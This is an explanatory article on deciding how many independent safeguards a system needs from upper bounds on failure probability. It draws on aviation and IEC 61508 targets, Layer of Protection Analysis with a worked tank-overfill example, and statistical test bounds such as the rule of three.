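# Using upper bounds on failure probability to decide how many independent safeguards a system needs

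## From a target risk to a number of safeguards

Safety engineers protect dangerous systems with safeguards, each of which can by itself stop a dangerous event from becoming a catastrophe. A relief valve on a pressure vessel is a safeguard, and so is a program that inspects a machine's commands and blocks the harmful ones. Depending on the industry, engineers may also call a safeguard a channel, a train, a layer or a barrier. No safeguard works every time, so most dangerous systems have several, and designers have to decide how many are enough.

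The number of safeguards a system needs depends on three quantities. Engineers need to know how often the system needs its safeguards, and they call each such occasion a demand. They also need some idea of each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a random demand. Finally, someone has to set a target risk, the highest frequency or probability of catastrophe they will accept.

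The failure probability of a good safeguard is usually hard to estimate because there are so few failures to count. Engineers cannot say whether the true figure is one in 200 or one in 2,000, but they can often show that it is no higher than, say, one in 100. This conservative upper bound can be enough to decide how many safeguards a system needs. Suppose each safeguard has this bound and they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails on the same demand. Then two fail together on at most one demand in 10,000, and three on at most one in a million. The designer can add safeguards until the product of the bounds falls below the target.

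### Safeguards in parallel and parts in series

This only works if any one safeguard is enough to prevent the catastrophe. In many systems, every part has to work. If a machine needs all of its hundred parts, and each works 99 times in a hundred and breaks independently of the others, the whole machine works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Engineers say such parts are in series, and each added part makes the machine less reliable. Safeguards are in parallel when any one of them is enough. Four parallel safeguards that each fail independently one time in a hundred all fail together once in 100 million demands, and adding more makes this even less likely.

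The multiplication is ordinary probability theory. Reliability engineers name the series version after Robert Lusser, an engineer who had worked on the German V-1 flying bomb. The reliability of a chain of independent parts is the product of the parts' reliabilities, so the chain can be less reliable than its least reliable part. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out the special case of n equally reliable parts, where the product is one part's reliability to the power n. The rule for parallel safeguards is the same, except that it multiplies probabilities of failing instead of probabilities of working.

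Whether devices are in parallel depends on how the designer connects them. A checking module is a safeguard that inspects a system's proposed action or output and can block it. Suppose a system has three such modules, and each misses one dangerous command in a hundred. If any module can block a command alone, all three miss the same command with probability 10⁻⁶. But if the designer reduces false alarms by blocking a command only when at least two modules flag it, a dangerous command gets through whenever two or more miss it. That raises the probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 300 times higher, even though the modules themselves are just as reliable. The three modules then count as one safeguard with that failure probability.

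### The formula

Here f is the number of demands a year, u is the upper bound on each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, n is the number of safeguards, and T is the target risk, in catastrophes a year.

The first safeguard fails on at most a fraction u of demands. Because the safeguards are independent, the second fails on at most a fraction u of the demands that got past the first, so both fail on at most u² of all demands. By the same step n safeguards all fail on at most uⁿ. With f demands a year, catastrophes therefore happen on average at most f × uⁿ times a year, and the designer needs

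f × uⁿ ≤ T.

Dividing by f and taking logarithms gives n × ln(u) ≤ ln(T/f). Since u is less than 1, ln(u) is negative, and dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(T/f) / ln(u),

rounded up to a whole number. The demand rate and the target enter only through the ratio T/f, which is the target risk per demand.

For example, suppose a system issues 100 dangerous commands a year and its owners will accept one catastrophe in a million years. T is then 10⁻⁶ a year, and the target per demand is 10⁻⁶ / 100 = 10⁻⁸. The table gives the number of checking modules needed for several values of the bound.

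| Upper bound u for each module | n before rounding | Modules needed | Catastrophes a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.03 | 5.25 | 6 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 | 6.15 | 7 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 26.58 | 27 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The four-module answer has no margin. If the bound were 0.011, or if there were 101 dangerous commands a year, the owners would need a fifth module. With u = 0.03, rounding up from 5.25 to 6 modules leaves the risk at less than a tenth of the target. This difference in margin comes only from rounding, but the margin is worth checking before anyone treats four modules as a robust answer.

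At u = 0.01, meeting a target a hundred times stricter takes only one more module, but weakening the bound from 0.01 to 0.1 doubles the number of modules needed for the same target. A module that catches only half of all dangerous commands would still count in principle, but the system would need 27 of them.

The safeguards can have different bounds, as long as the product of those bounds does not exceed T/f. Two modules at 0.001 and one at 0.01 reach 10⁻⁸, the same as four modules at 0.01. The demand rate should also be an upper bound. If the owners think there are about 100 dangerous commands a year but can rule out only rates above 1,000, then 1,000 is the figure to use, and the system needs five modules at u = 0.01.

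Counting failures per demand works better for a module that checks each command afresh than for a valve, because a valve that has rusted open fails on every demand until somebody finds the fault. Where demands come more often than tests, engineers usually work with dangerous failures per hour instead. The whole calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and even separately built safeguards often don't.

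### Where targets come from

Civil aviation has the best-known target, one in a billion. The current American version is in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced guidance from 1988. It covers failure conditions, which are dangerous or troublesome states caused by one or more failures. A "catastrophic" condition, which would kill two or more people, normally with the loss of the airplane, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one.

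The FAA traces these numbers to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour, and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of such accidents. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all the systems together. Checking every hazard against one shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

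The tenth and the hundred are both round guesses, and the result depends directly on them. An airplane with 300 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. Accidents can still happen at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If all the airplanes of one type fly 100 million hours between them, a single condition at the limit has roughly a one in ten chance of occurring, and a hundred such conditions would be expected to cause about ten accidents. The FAA doesn't present these values as goals for the accident rate, but keeps them because airplanes designed under them and the accompanying qualitative rules have had an acceptable record in service.

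Under those qualitative rules, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable, and the FAA counts as a single failure any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. In the formula, n must therefore normally be at least 2, however small u is. Another rule covers pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The hidden failure should have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and the other should have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour on an airplane that already has the hidden one. Multiplying the two caps gives 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is still ten times too high, so the manufacturer has to get at least one of the probabilities below its cap. The caps seem intended to stop a very reliable safeguard from making up for a poor one.

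The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 set targets for safeguards, whereas the aviation figures set limits on accidents. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides by the consultancy Kenexis, a level 1 safeguard has a probability of failure on demand between 0.1 and 0.01. Each higher level is ten times stricter, and at level 4 the probability is between 0.0001 and 0.00001. An engineer first works out how much risk reduction is missing and then reads off the level that the new safeguard must reach. For safeguards that face demands more than about once a year, as in the example of the 100 commands, the standard defines the levels by dangerous failures per hour instead.

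The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 5 of the third edition, which covers methods for choosing a safety integrity level, and planned to publish it in September 2026. In Part 1, the IEC has clarified that the scope covers artificial intelligence as a class of software technology, but it limits the requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The chemical and oil industries have their own version, IEC 61511. The IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment to Part 1.

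Nuclear regulators set goals for the risk to people who live near a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals are relative. A plant should add no more than a tenth of one percent to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, and a matching goal covers cancer. These goals are hard to design against, so engineers mostly work with the frequency of reactor core damage instead, with a customary US ceiling of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission chose an absolute figure in 2003, an individual risk of death of no more than 10⁻⁶ a year.

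British regulators and the fuel industry have set targets that depend on the number of deaths. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009) treats an accident scenario that would kill one person as broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁵ a year. The threshold falls to 10⁻⁶ for two to ten deaths and to 10⁻⁷ for 11 to 50. Above these thresholds, over the range the group tabulates, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. These thresholds apply to one scenario at one tank. For a whole site, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year, a limit 2,000 times looser than 10⁻⁷. The limit is looser partly because it marks where risk becomes intolerable rather than where it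 becomes broadly acceptable, and partly because a site has many scenarios.

Before putting a target into the formula, one has to check its unit. Targets can be set per flight hour, per reactor-year, per person or per scenario, and a careless conversion between these can hide a good deal of risk. The FAA forbids one such conversion. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, the manufacturer must use its probability per flight as the hourly figure, because averaging it over ten hours of cruising would understate the risk.

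The number of safeguards also depends on how many hazards share the target, because the frequencies of different catastrophes add up. If the owners of a system will accept 10⁻⁶ catastrophes a year from all causes, the targets for the separate hazards must sum to no more than 10⁻⁶. If the 100 dangerous commands a year are one of ten hazards with equal shares, each hazard gets 10⁻⁷ a year and the target per demand becomes 10⁻⁹. The number of modules needed at u = 0.01 then rises from four to five. At u = 0.03 and u = 0.05 it stays at six and seven, because rounding up to a whole module had already left enough margin. With a hundred hazards, as in the Concorde calculation, the three numbers become five, seven and eight, each one more than at first. The shares need not be equal, so an engineer can give a larger one to the hazard that is hardest to guard against, provided the total stays within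 10⁻⁶.

### Layer of Protection Analysis

Chemical engineers count safeguards explicitly, using a method called Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA). According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, project teams and managers used to debate how many protection layers a plant needed and how strong they should be, and the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won. LOPA grew out of these debates. In the late 1980s, an American industry code called for "sufficient layers of protection" as part of good safety management. CCPS sketched a numerical method in 1993, several companies developed their own versions, and a 1997 conference in Atlanta led to the book. CCPS notes that some companies write the required number of independent layers directly into their risk criteria.

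The method has since spread very widely. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a paper by the method's originators, says that probably several million analyses have been done to date. It also criticizes many abuses of the method, some of them now ingrained across the industry.

In its simplest form, LOPA is the formula above in powers of ten. Kenexis gives the example of a distillation column whose pressure control fails about once in ten years, which could burst the column and kill someone. The target for a single death is 10⁻⁵ a year, so the plant's safeguards must reduce the frequency by four factors of ten. A well-maintained relief valve provides two. The other two must come from another safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown system at safety integrity level 2.

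Most of the work is deciding what counts as a layer. The Process Safety Leadership Group sets three tests: a layer must be independent of the fault that starts the accident and of every other layer, effective enough to prevent the accident by itself and in time, and auditable, so that the operator can keep checking that it still works. Kenexis adds that a layer must cut the risk at least tenfold, that training and preventive maintenance do not count as layers, and that an analyst may take credit for the human operator only once. An alarm counts only as part of a layer that also includes the person who hears it, whatever they use to communicate, and the valve they must then close or the pump they must stop.

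By convention, there is also a limit to how low a failure probability analysts can claim for some layers. An alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system gets 0.1 at best, and so does an automatic trip that does not conform to IEC 61511. This figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the actual failure probability, and using it spares the analyst from having to defend a lower one.

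*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through a full example. Chambers, a specialist at the HSE, helped write the British guidance that followed the Buncefield explosion of December 2005, in which a gasoline tank overflowed and the vapour cloud ignited. In the example, ships fill a similar tank 50 times a year, and each fill takes 24 hours. The numbers are typical of the studies that companies submitted to the regulator, but Chambers does not endorse them for use elsewhere.

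Five faults can start an overfill. The automatic level gauge may stick or read low, with a frequency of 0.1 a year. IEC 61511 doesn't let an analyst claim a much lower rate for an ordinary control system, because it sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in eleven years. The tank's inlet valve may fail to close, with a frequency of 0.02 a year. These two faults matter only while a ship is unloading, which happens 50 times a year for 24 hours each, or 13.7% of the year. The other three faults are human errors: opening the valves to the wrong tank, miscalculating the free space, or pumping too much from the ship. Chambers assumes that operators choose the wrong tank once in 200 operations, or 0.25 times a year at 50 operations a year, and uses the same frequency for the other two errors.

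An overfill causes a deadly explosion only if the weather is calm enough for a large vapour cloud to form (probability 0.03), the cloud ignites after a delay (0.8), and someone is within reach (taken as certain). Multiplying these probabilities gives a factor of 0.024.

There are three layers of protection. An operator in the control room responds to the level gauge's high-level alarm. A second operator in the field checks the level independently at set intervals. A separate sensor trips an automatic shut-off when the level is very high. Each layer gets a failure probability of 0.1.

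| Starting fault | Times a year | Chance of a deadly explosion | Alarm | Field check | Automatic trip | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.0137 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ship pumps too much | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
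| Inlet valve stays open | 0.00274 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All faults | | | | | | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ |

The alarm gets no credit in two of the rows, where its value is 1. In the first row, the alarm would not sound because it takes its reading from the gauge that has failed. In the last row, the operator would hear the alarm but could not use the stuck valve to stop the flow. Under the Process Safety Leadership Group's rules, a layer may not rely on the component whose failure started the trouble.

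Because the explosion could reach members of the public outside the site, Chambers sets the target at 10⁻⁷ a year. The three existing layers leave the risk about 220 times too high, so the site needs a further safeguard that fails on no more than 10⁻⁷ / (2.19 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.00456 of demands, or roughly one in 220. That falls within safety integrity level 2, but meeting level 2 is not enough, because a system that fails once in 110 demands is also level 2 and would leave the risk at twice the target. If the only layers available each had a failure probability of 0.1, the site would need three more, making six in all.

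Chambers's paper is mainly a warning against considering the starting faults one at a time and designing for the worst, as many analysts do. In this example, the worst single fault needs a safeguard with a failure probability of 0.0167, which is only level 1. That safeguard would bring the risk from each fault below the target, but the combined risk from all five would be about 3.7 times the target. This is the same mistake as failing to divide a target among hazards, made at the level of individual faults.

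The number of safeguards needed also depends heavily on how strictly the analyst applies the independence test. In Chambers's example, the field operator stops an overfill by setting off the automatic trip, which is also the third layer. If the trip's shut-off valve sticks, both layers fail together. An analyst who counted the two as one layer with a failure probability of 0.1 would put the total at 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The missing safeguard could then fail no more than once in about 2,200 demands, which is level 3.

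## What a conservative upper bound is and how it differs from an estimate

The number of safeguards the formula gives is only as trustworthy as the value of u used in it. Engineers call many values of u conservative, but they mean at least four different things by the word.

People sometimes use "conservative upper bound" to mean a best estimate with a margin added. A best estimate is the figure someone thinks is closest to the truth, and it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the designers of a checking module think it misses about 3 dangerous commands in 1,000, they might write down 0.01 to be safe. Whether that is safe depends on how far off their estimate could be, and often nobody has worked that out. Multiplying by about three may be generous for a mass-produced valve but useless for a new piece of software.

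Testers calculate a statistical confidence bound from test results. If they repeated the whole trial many times, the method for calculating a 95% upper bound would give a figure at or above the true failure probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many trials, not the chance that a particular bound is high enough, because a bound that has already been calculated either is or isn't.

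A bound can also limit an assessor's average belief. Someone who is unsure of a failure probability can find their probability of a failure on the next demand by averaging the possible values, weighting each by how likely it seems. Few assessors can state all the weights. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor state only a few, then find the complete set of beliefs that fits them and is least favourable to the software. For example, an assessor may be 95% sure that a module fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and have no view about the other 5%. In the worst case, the module fails exactly that often with probability 0.95 and fails every time with probability 0.05. The average is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.051, so the assessor's average belief could be about 51 times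 the 95% bound. Salako and Muhammad call this conservatism "relative, not absolute", because the beliefs that are worst for one claim about the software may not be worst for another.

Finally, some bounds follow from theory. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, points out that no machine, however intelligent, can use a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, because mathematicians have proved this impossible. Such a bound has no confidence percentage, but it holds only if the premises are true and the proof contains no mistake.

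### Why a crude bound can be enough

Kornai explains the use of bounds with an example. The owner of 1,000 books wants to keep the best 500, and has a computer that can evaluate a billion selections a second. The exact number of selections is 1000!/(500!)², which is tedious to work out. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections of any size. These fall into 1,001 groups by size, from 0 to 1,000 books, and the group with 500 books is the largest, so it must contain more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰/1,001 selections, or about 10²⁹⁸. The computer would need more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds to try them all, far longer than the estimated lifetime of the universe.

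The true number of selections is about 25 times larger than this bound, but the difference doesn't matter to the owner. Kornai describes the method as giving up precision to gain reliability. The crude argument uses only addition and a comparison of sizes, so it leaves little room for error. Kornai wants arguments this simple because the paper is about artificial general intelligence, for which it derives a limit of one error in 10⁶⁴ logic operations.

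The library owner needs a lower bound, to know that a number is too large. Safety engineers need an upper bound, but the reasoning is the same. If the target risk per demand is 10⁻⁸ and the system has six independent modules, each module may miss up to 4.6% of dangerous commands. Once testers can show that none misses more than 3%, the owners can stop. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 2% or 0.02%. A best estimate of 2% may well be closer to the truth than the bound of 3%, but the owners couldn't rely on it without also knowing how far off it might be.

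If the testers can only show that each module misses no more than 6%, the product is 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is above the target. The owners then don't know whether the system meets the target or falls short of it.

### Bounds on the risk from a particle collider

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examines a case in which physicists confused the probabilities a bound rules out with those it leaves open. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. There were good theoretical arguments that this could not happen, but two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One group argued from the Moon's survival for 4.5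 billion years. Its bounds on the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the assumptions. The other group argued from the observed rate of supernovae, and its main bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Kent insists that these figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The Moon's survival is evidence against risks above a certain level, but it doesn't show how far below that level the true risk is, and if current physics is right, the risk is exactly zero.

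According to Kent, people who have only a bound to rely on should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew that the risk was equal to it. About six billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would mean 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 10⁻⁵ would mean 60,000. Kent doubts that anyone would have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The 120 is the number of expected deaths that the bound does not rule out, rather than a forecast, and theoretical arguments might still rule them out. Kent warns, though, that these arguments are not independent of the bounds, because the physicists needed theoretical assumptions to derive the bounds.

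The group with the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, so the bound for the whole period is 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1, which every probability satisfies.

In a note added in 2015, Kent asks how much confidence the Moon-based bounds deserve. They correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, so even if the risk had been as high as the bound, the Moon would have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of encountering none and surviving. For 95% confidence, the average would have to be about three, since e⁻³ is about 5%, and the bounds would be roughly three times higher.

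### From the parts to the whole

A designer who has a bound for each part usually puts those bounds into the formula for the system's risk to get a bound for the system. This works only if the system's risk never falls when a part's failure probability rises. Engineers call such a system coherent.

*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail. The car fails if either its engine or its battery does. If these fail independently with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the phone's failure probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, multiplying those two endpoints by 0.46 gives a failure probability for the trip between 0.23 and 0.368, without the need to check the values in between.

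The reason is simple when the parts fail independently. Let p be one part's failure probability, and keep the others fixed. The system's risk is

p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀,

where R₁ is the risk when that part has failed and R₀ is the risk when it works. As p rises, the risk changes at the rate R₁ − R₀, which is never negative as long as a failed part never makes the system safer.

Occasionally a failed part does make the system safer. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, describes a gas pipe with an isolation valve that closes when gas leaks out further along. If the valve stays open, the gas can reach an ignition source and explode. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it and a relief valve has to open. If the relief valve sticks, the pipe can burst next to a second ignition source that is always present. With L for the probability of a leak, V for the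 isolation valve failing, I for ignition and R for the relief valve failing, the probability of an explosion is

L × [V × I + (1 − V) × R].

Jahanian sets all four inputs at 0.05, which gives a probability of explosion of 0.0025. If the relief valve is worse and R is 0.1, the probability rises to about 0.0049. An analyst who wants to be cautious about the isolation valve might then raise V from 0.05 to 0.5, but this would lower the calculated probability to about 0.0038 and make the plant look safer. To get a valid bound, the analyst can replace the factor (1 − V) with 1, so that raising V no longer lowers the result. With Jahanian's original numbers, this gives 0.002625, which is only 5% too high.

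### Adding risks without independence

Adding the risks of different hazards gives an upper bound on the total risk even if the hazards are not independent, whereas multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards requires independence. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a result called the union bound or Boole's inequality. The sum can be too high because it double-counts cases where two of the events happen together.

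This is why the owners in the earlier example could safely divide 10⁻⁶ a year among ten hazards. One earthquake might set off several of the hazards at once, but the combined probability would still be at most 10 × 10⁻⁷. Jahanian calls the sum the most conservative of the usual upper bounds. If the ten hazards are independent, the sum exceeds the exact answer by less than one part in a million, because each hazard is so rare. If they always happen together, the sum is ten times too high, which is the largest possible overestimate.

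Engineers also use the union bound to divide the risk within a single task. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a route planner for small automated aircraft. A passenger might accept a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone, and the planner must divide that allowance among the constraints on the route. Some earlier methods gave every constraint an equal share, which was safe but wasteful. This planner can vary the shares to find a more efficient route within the same total.

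For safeguards in parallel, the corresponding bound without independence is very weak. They cannot all fail more often than the best of them fails, and no tighter bound follows from the separate bounds alone. Four modules with a bound of 0.01 each have a joint bound of 0.01 without independence and 10⁻⁸ with it, so assuming independence lowers the bound by a factor of a million.

### How pessimism compounds and confidence erodes

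Multiplying upper bounds compounds the pessimism in them. If the bound on each of four independent safeguards is three times the true figure, the product is 3⁴ = 81 times the true risk. This can change the design. In the earlier table, using a bound of 0.03 instead of 0.01 raised the number of modules from four to six. Adding bounds does not compound the pessimism, so if an analyst overstates each of ten hazards threefold, the total is also three times too high.

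*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes the same compounding in American cancer regulation. An analyst who multiplies five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, overstates the expected risk by a factor of 32. For one dry-cleaning fluid, experts tried two plausible values for each of three factors and got answers that differed by a factor of 35,000. *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases*, a British nuclear industry guide, warns that too much conservatism can be "the enemy of safety". It recommends making the analysis conservative overall without requiring every input to be conservative.

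Combining bounds lowers confidence. If four safeguards each have a 95% confidence bound, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is too low is up to 20%, so the guaranteed confidence that all four hold is only 80%. If the four sets of tests are independent, it rises slightly to 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. To guarantee 95% confidence in all four without assuming independence, the testers need a 98.75% confidence bound on each.

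The product of the bounds can be much too pessimistic and still have a weaker guarantee than any one of them. If one bound is slightly too low, the others are often high enough to make up for it, but the 80% figure doesn't reflect this. Testers can often get a better result by calculating one bound for the whole system.

Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example with two parts in series. One part passed all six of its tests and the other passed all eight. Separate 95% lower limits on the parts' reliabilities are 0.607 and 0.688, and multiplying them gives a lower limit of 0.417 on the system's reliability, with 90% confidence. The system's limit can also be calculated directly. If the parts have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the system's reliability is R = r₁ × r₂. The chance of passing all 14 tests is r₁⁶ × r₂⁸, which cannot exceed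 R⁶. If R were below 0.681, that chance would be below 10%, so the direct calculation gives a lower limit of 0.681 from the same tests, also with 90% confidence.

### Comparing hazards by their upper bounds

An upper bound works well for checking one design against a target, but it can mislead when used to decide which hazard deserves the next safeguard. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, with A twice as dangerous as B. If analysts overstate the risk from A by a factor of two and from B by a factor of ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A.

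The same thing can happen with safeguards. Suppose that hazard A causes two catastrophes per million years and hazard B causes one, but the owners know only upper bounds of 4 for A and 10 for B. They can afford one more safeguard, which would cut either risk tenfold. They protect B because that reduces the sum of the bounds the most, from 14 to 5. The true total is then 2.1 catastrophes per million years, whereas protecting A would have made it 1.2. Every bound is correct and the system is coherent, yet the owners have chosen the more dangerous design because the bound for B is ten times the true rate and the bound for A is only twice the true rate.

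Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that regulators use expected values for such choices. If scientists give a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is almost twice the most likely figure but a fifth of the upper one. However, somebody has to supply the 90% and the 10%, and engineers often turn to bounds because they cannot defend such weights. Even then, they can check whether the ranking changes when they use less pessimistic figures.

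A real comparison of this kind arose in 1985, when the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on lead in gasoline. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who had breathed more than 1,000 times the concentration in ordinary air. For lead, it had counted only effects documented at or near current exposure levels, and its estimate of deaths from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing a high estimate for benzene with a low one for lead could have blocked the rule. It didn't, partly because even the inflated benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations, while the agency thought that removing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths.

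## How tests and limited beliefs give an upper bound for one safeguard

The earlier examples assumed a bound for each module. To find a bound, testers usually send the module a series of dangerous commands and count how many it misses.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a module misses each dangerous command with an unknown probability p, independently of the others, and it catches all N of the commands that the testers send. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance would be only 5%:

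(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of 0.01 requires 299 tests without a failure, and a bound of 10⁻⁸ requires about 300 million. The same arithmetic applies to hardware testing. In an example from Electronics Cooling's *A Failure to Fail* (2025), increasing the sample sixfold, to 150, raised the reliability testers could claim to only 98%.

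Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra tests than lowering the bound. Since ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(0.01) is about −4.6, raising confidence in the same bound from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many tests, while a bound ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

In the example with 100 dangerous commands a year, the whole system could fail on at most one command in 100 million. Testing the system as a single unit would take 300 million clean tests to show this. Testing four modules separately would take 299 clean tests each, or 1,196 in total, which is about 250,000 times fewer.

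To guarantee 95% confidence in all four bounds together, testers can raise each bound to 98.75% confidence, which takes 437 tests per module, or 1,748 in total. They need far fewer tests if they calculate one bound for the whole system, as Li did for two parts in series. For any given product of the four miss probabilities, the modules are most likely to pass all their tests when the four probabilities are equal. So if the product were above 10⁻⁸, the chance that all four modules pass 75 tests each would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the four sets of tests are independent, passing all 300 tests therefore gives 95% confidence that the product is no higher than 10⁻⁸.

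All of this saving depends on the modules failing independently, because testing each module separately doesn't measure how often two modules miss the same command.

### When some tests fail

The rule of three is a special case of a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If k of the N tests fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures has a 5% chance. The probability of exactly i failures is C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of N. The testers sum these probabilities for i = 0, 1, …, k and find the p that makes the total 0.05. With k = 0, the sum is (1 − p)ᴺ.

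If one of the 299 tests fails, the bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.016, although the best estimate of the failure probability is 1/299, or about 0.0033. To support a bound of 0.01, the testers need 473 tests with one failure, 628 with two or 773 with three.

Testers have to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose a module's true miss probability is just above 0.01, and after each failure the testers repair it and start a new run of 299 tests. Even if the repairs don't help, each run has almost a 5% chance of having no failures, so after 14 runs the module will probably have passed one. As Salako and Muhammad explain, Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing.

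### The limits of testing

For a system that runs continuously, testers bound the failure rate per hour. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/t after t hours without a failure. Supporting aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour this way would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at the same time.

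Two 1993 papers argued that no statistical technique can get around this limit for software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but the observer can be 95% sure of only about 53 more. To have an even chance of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test, an observer must, in effect, have believed before the test that the program was that reliable.

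The other paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came from NASA's Langley Research Center. In it, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is meant to have a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even if engineers tested ten copies at once, they would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether programmers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

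Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find first the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

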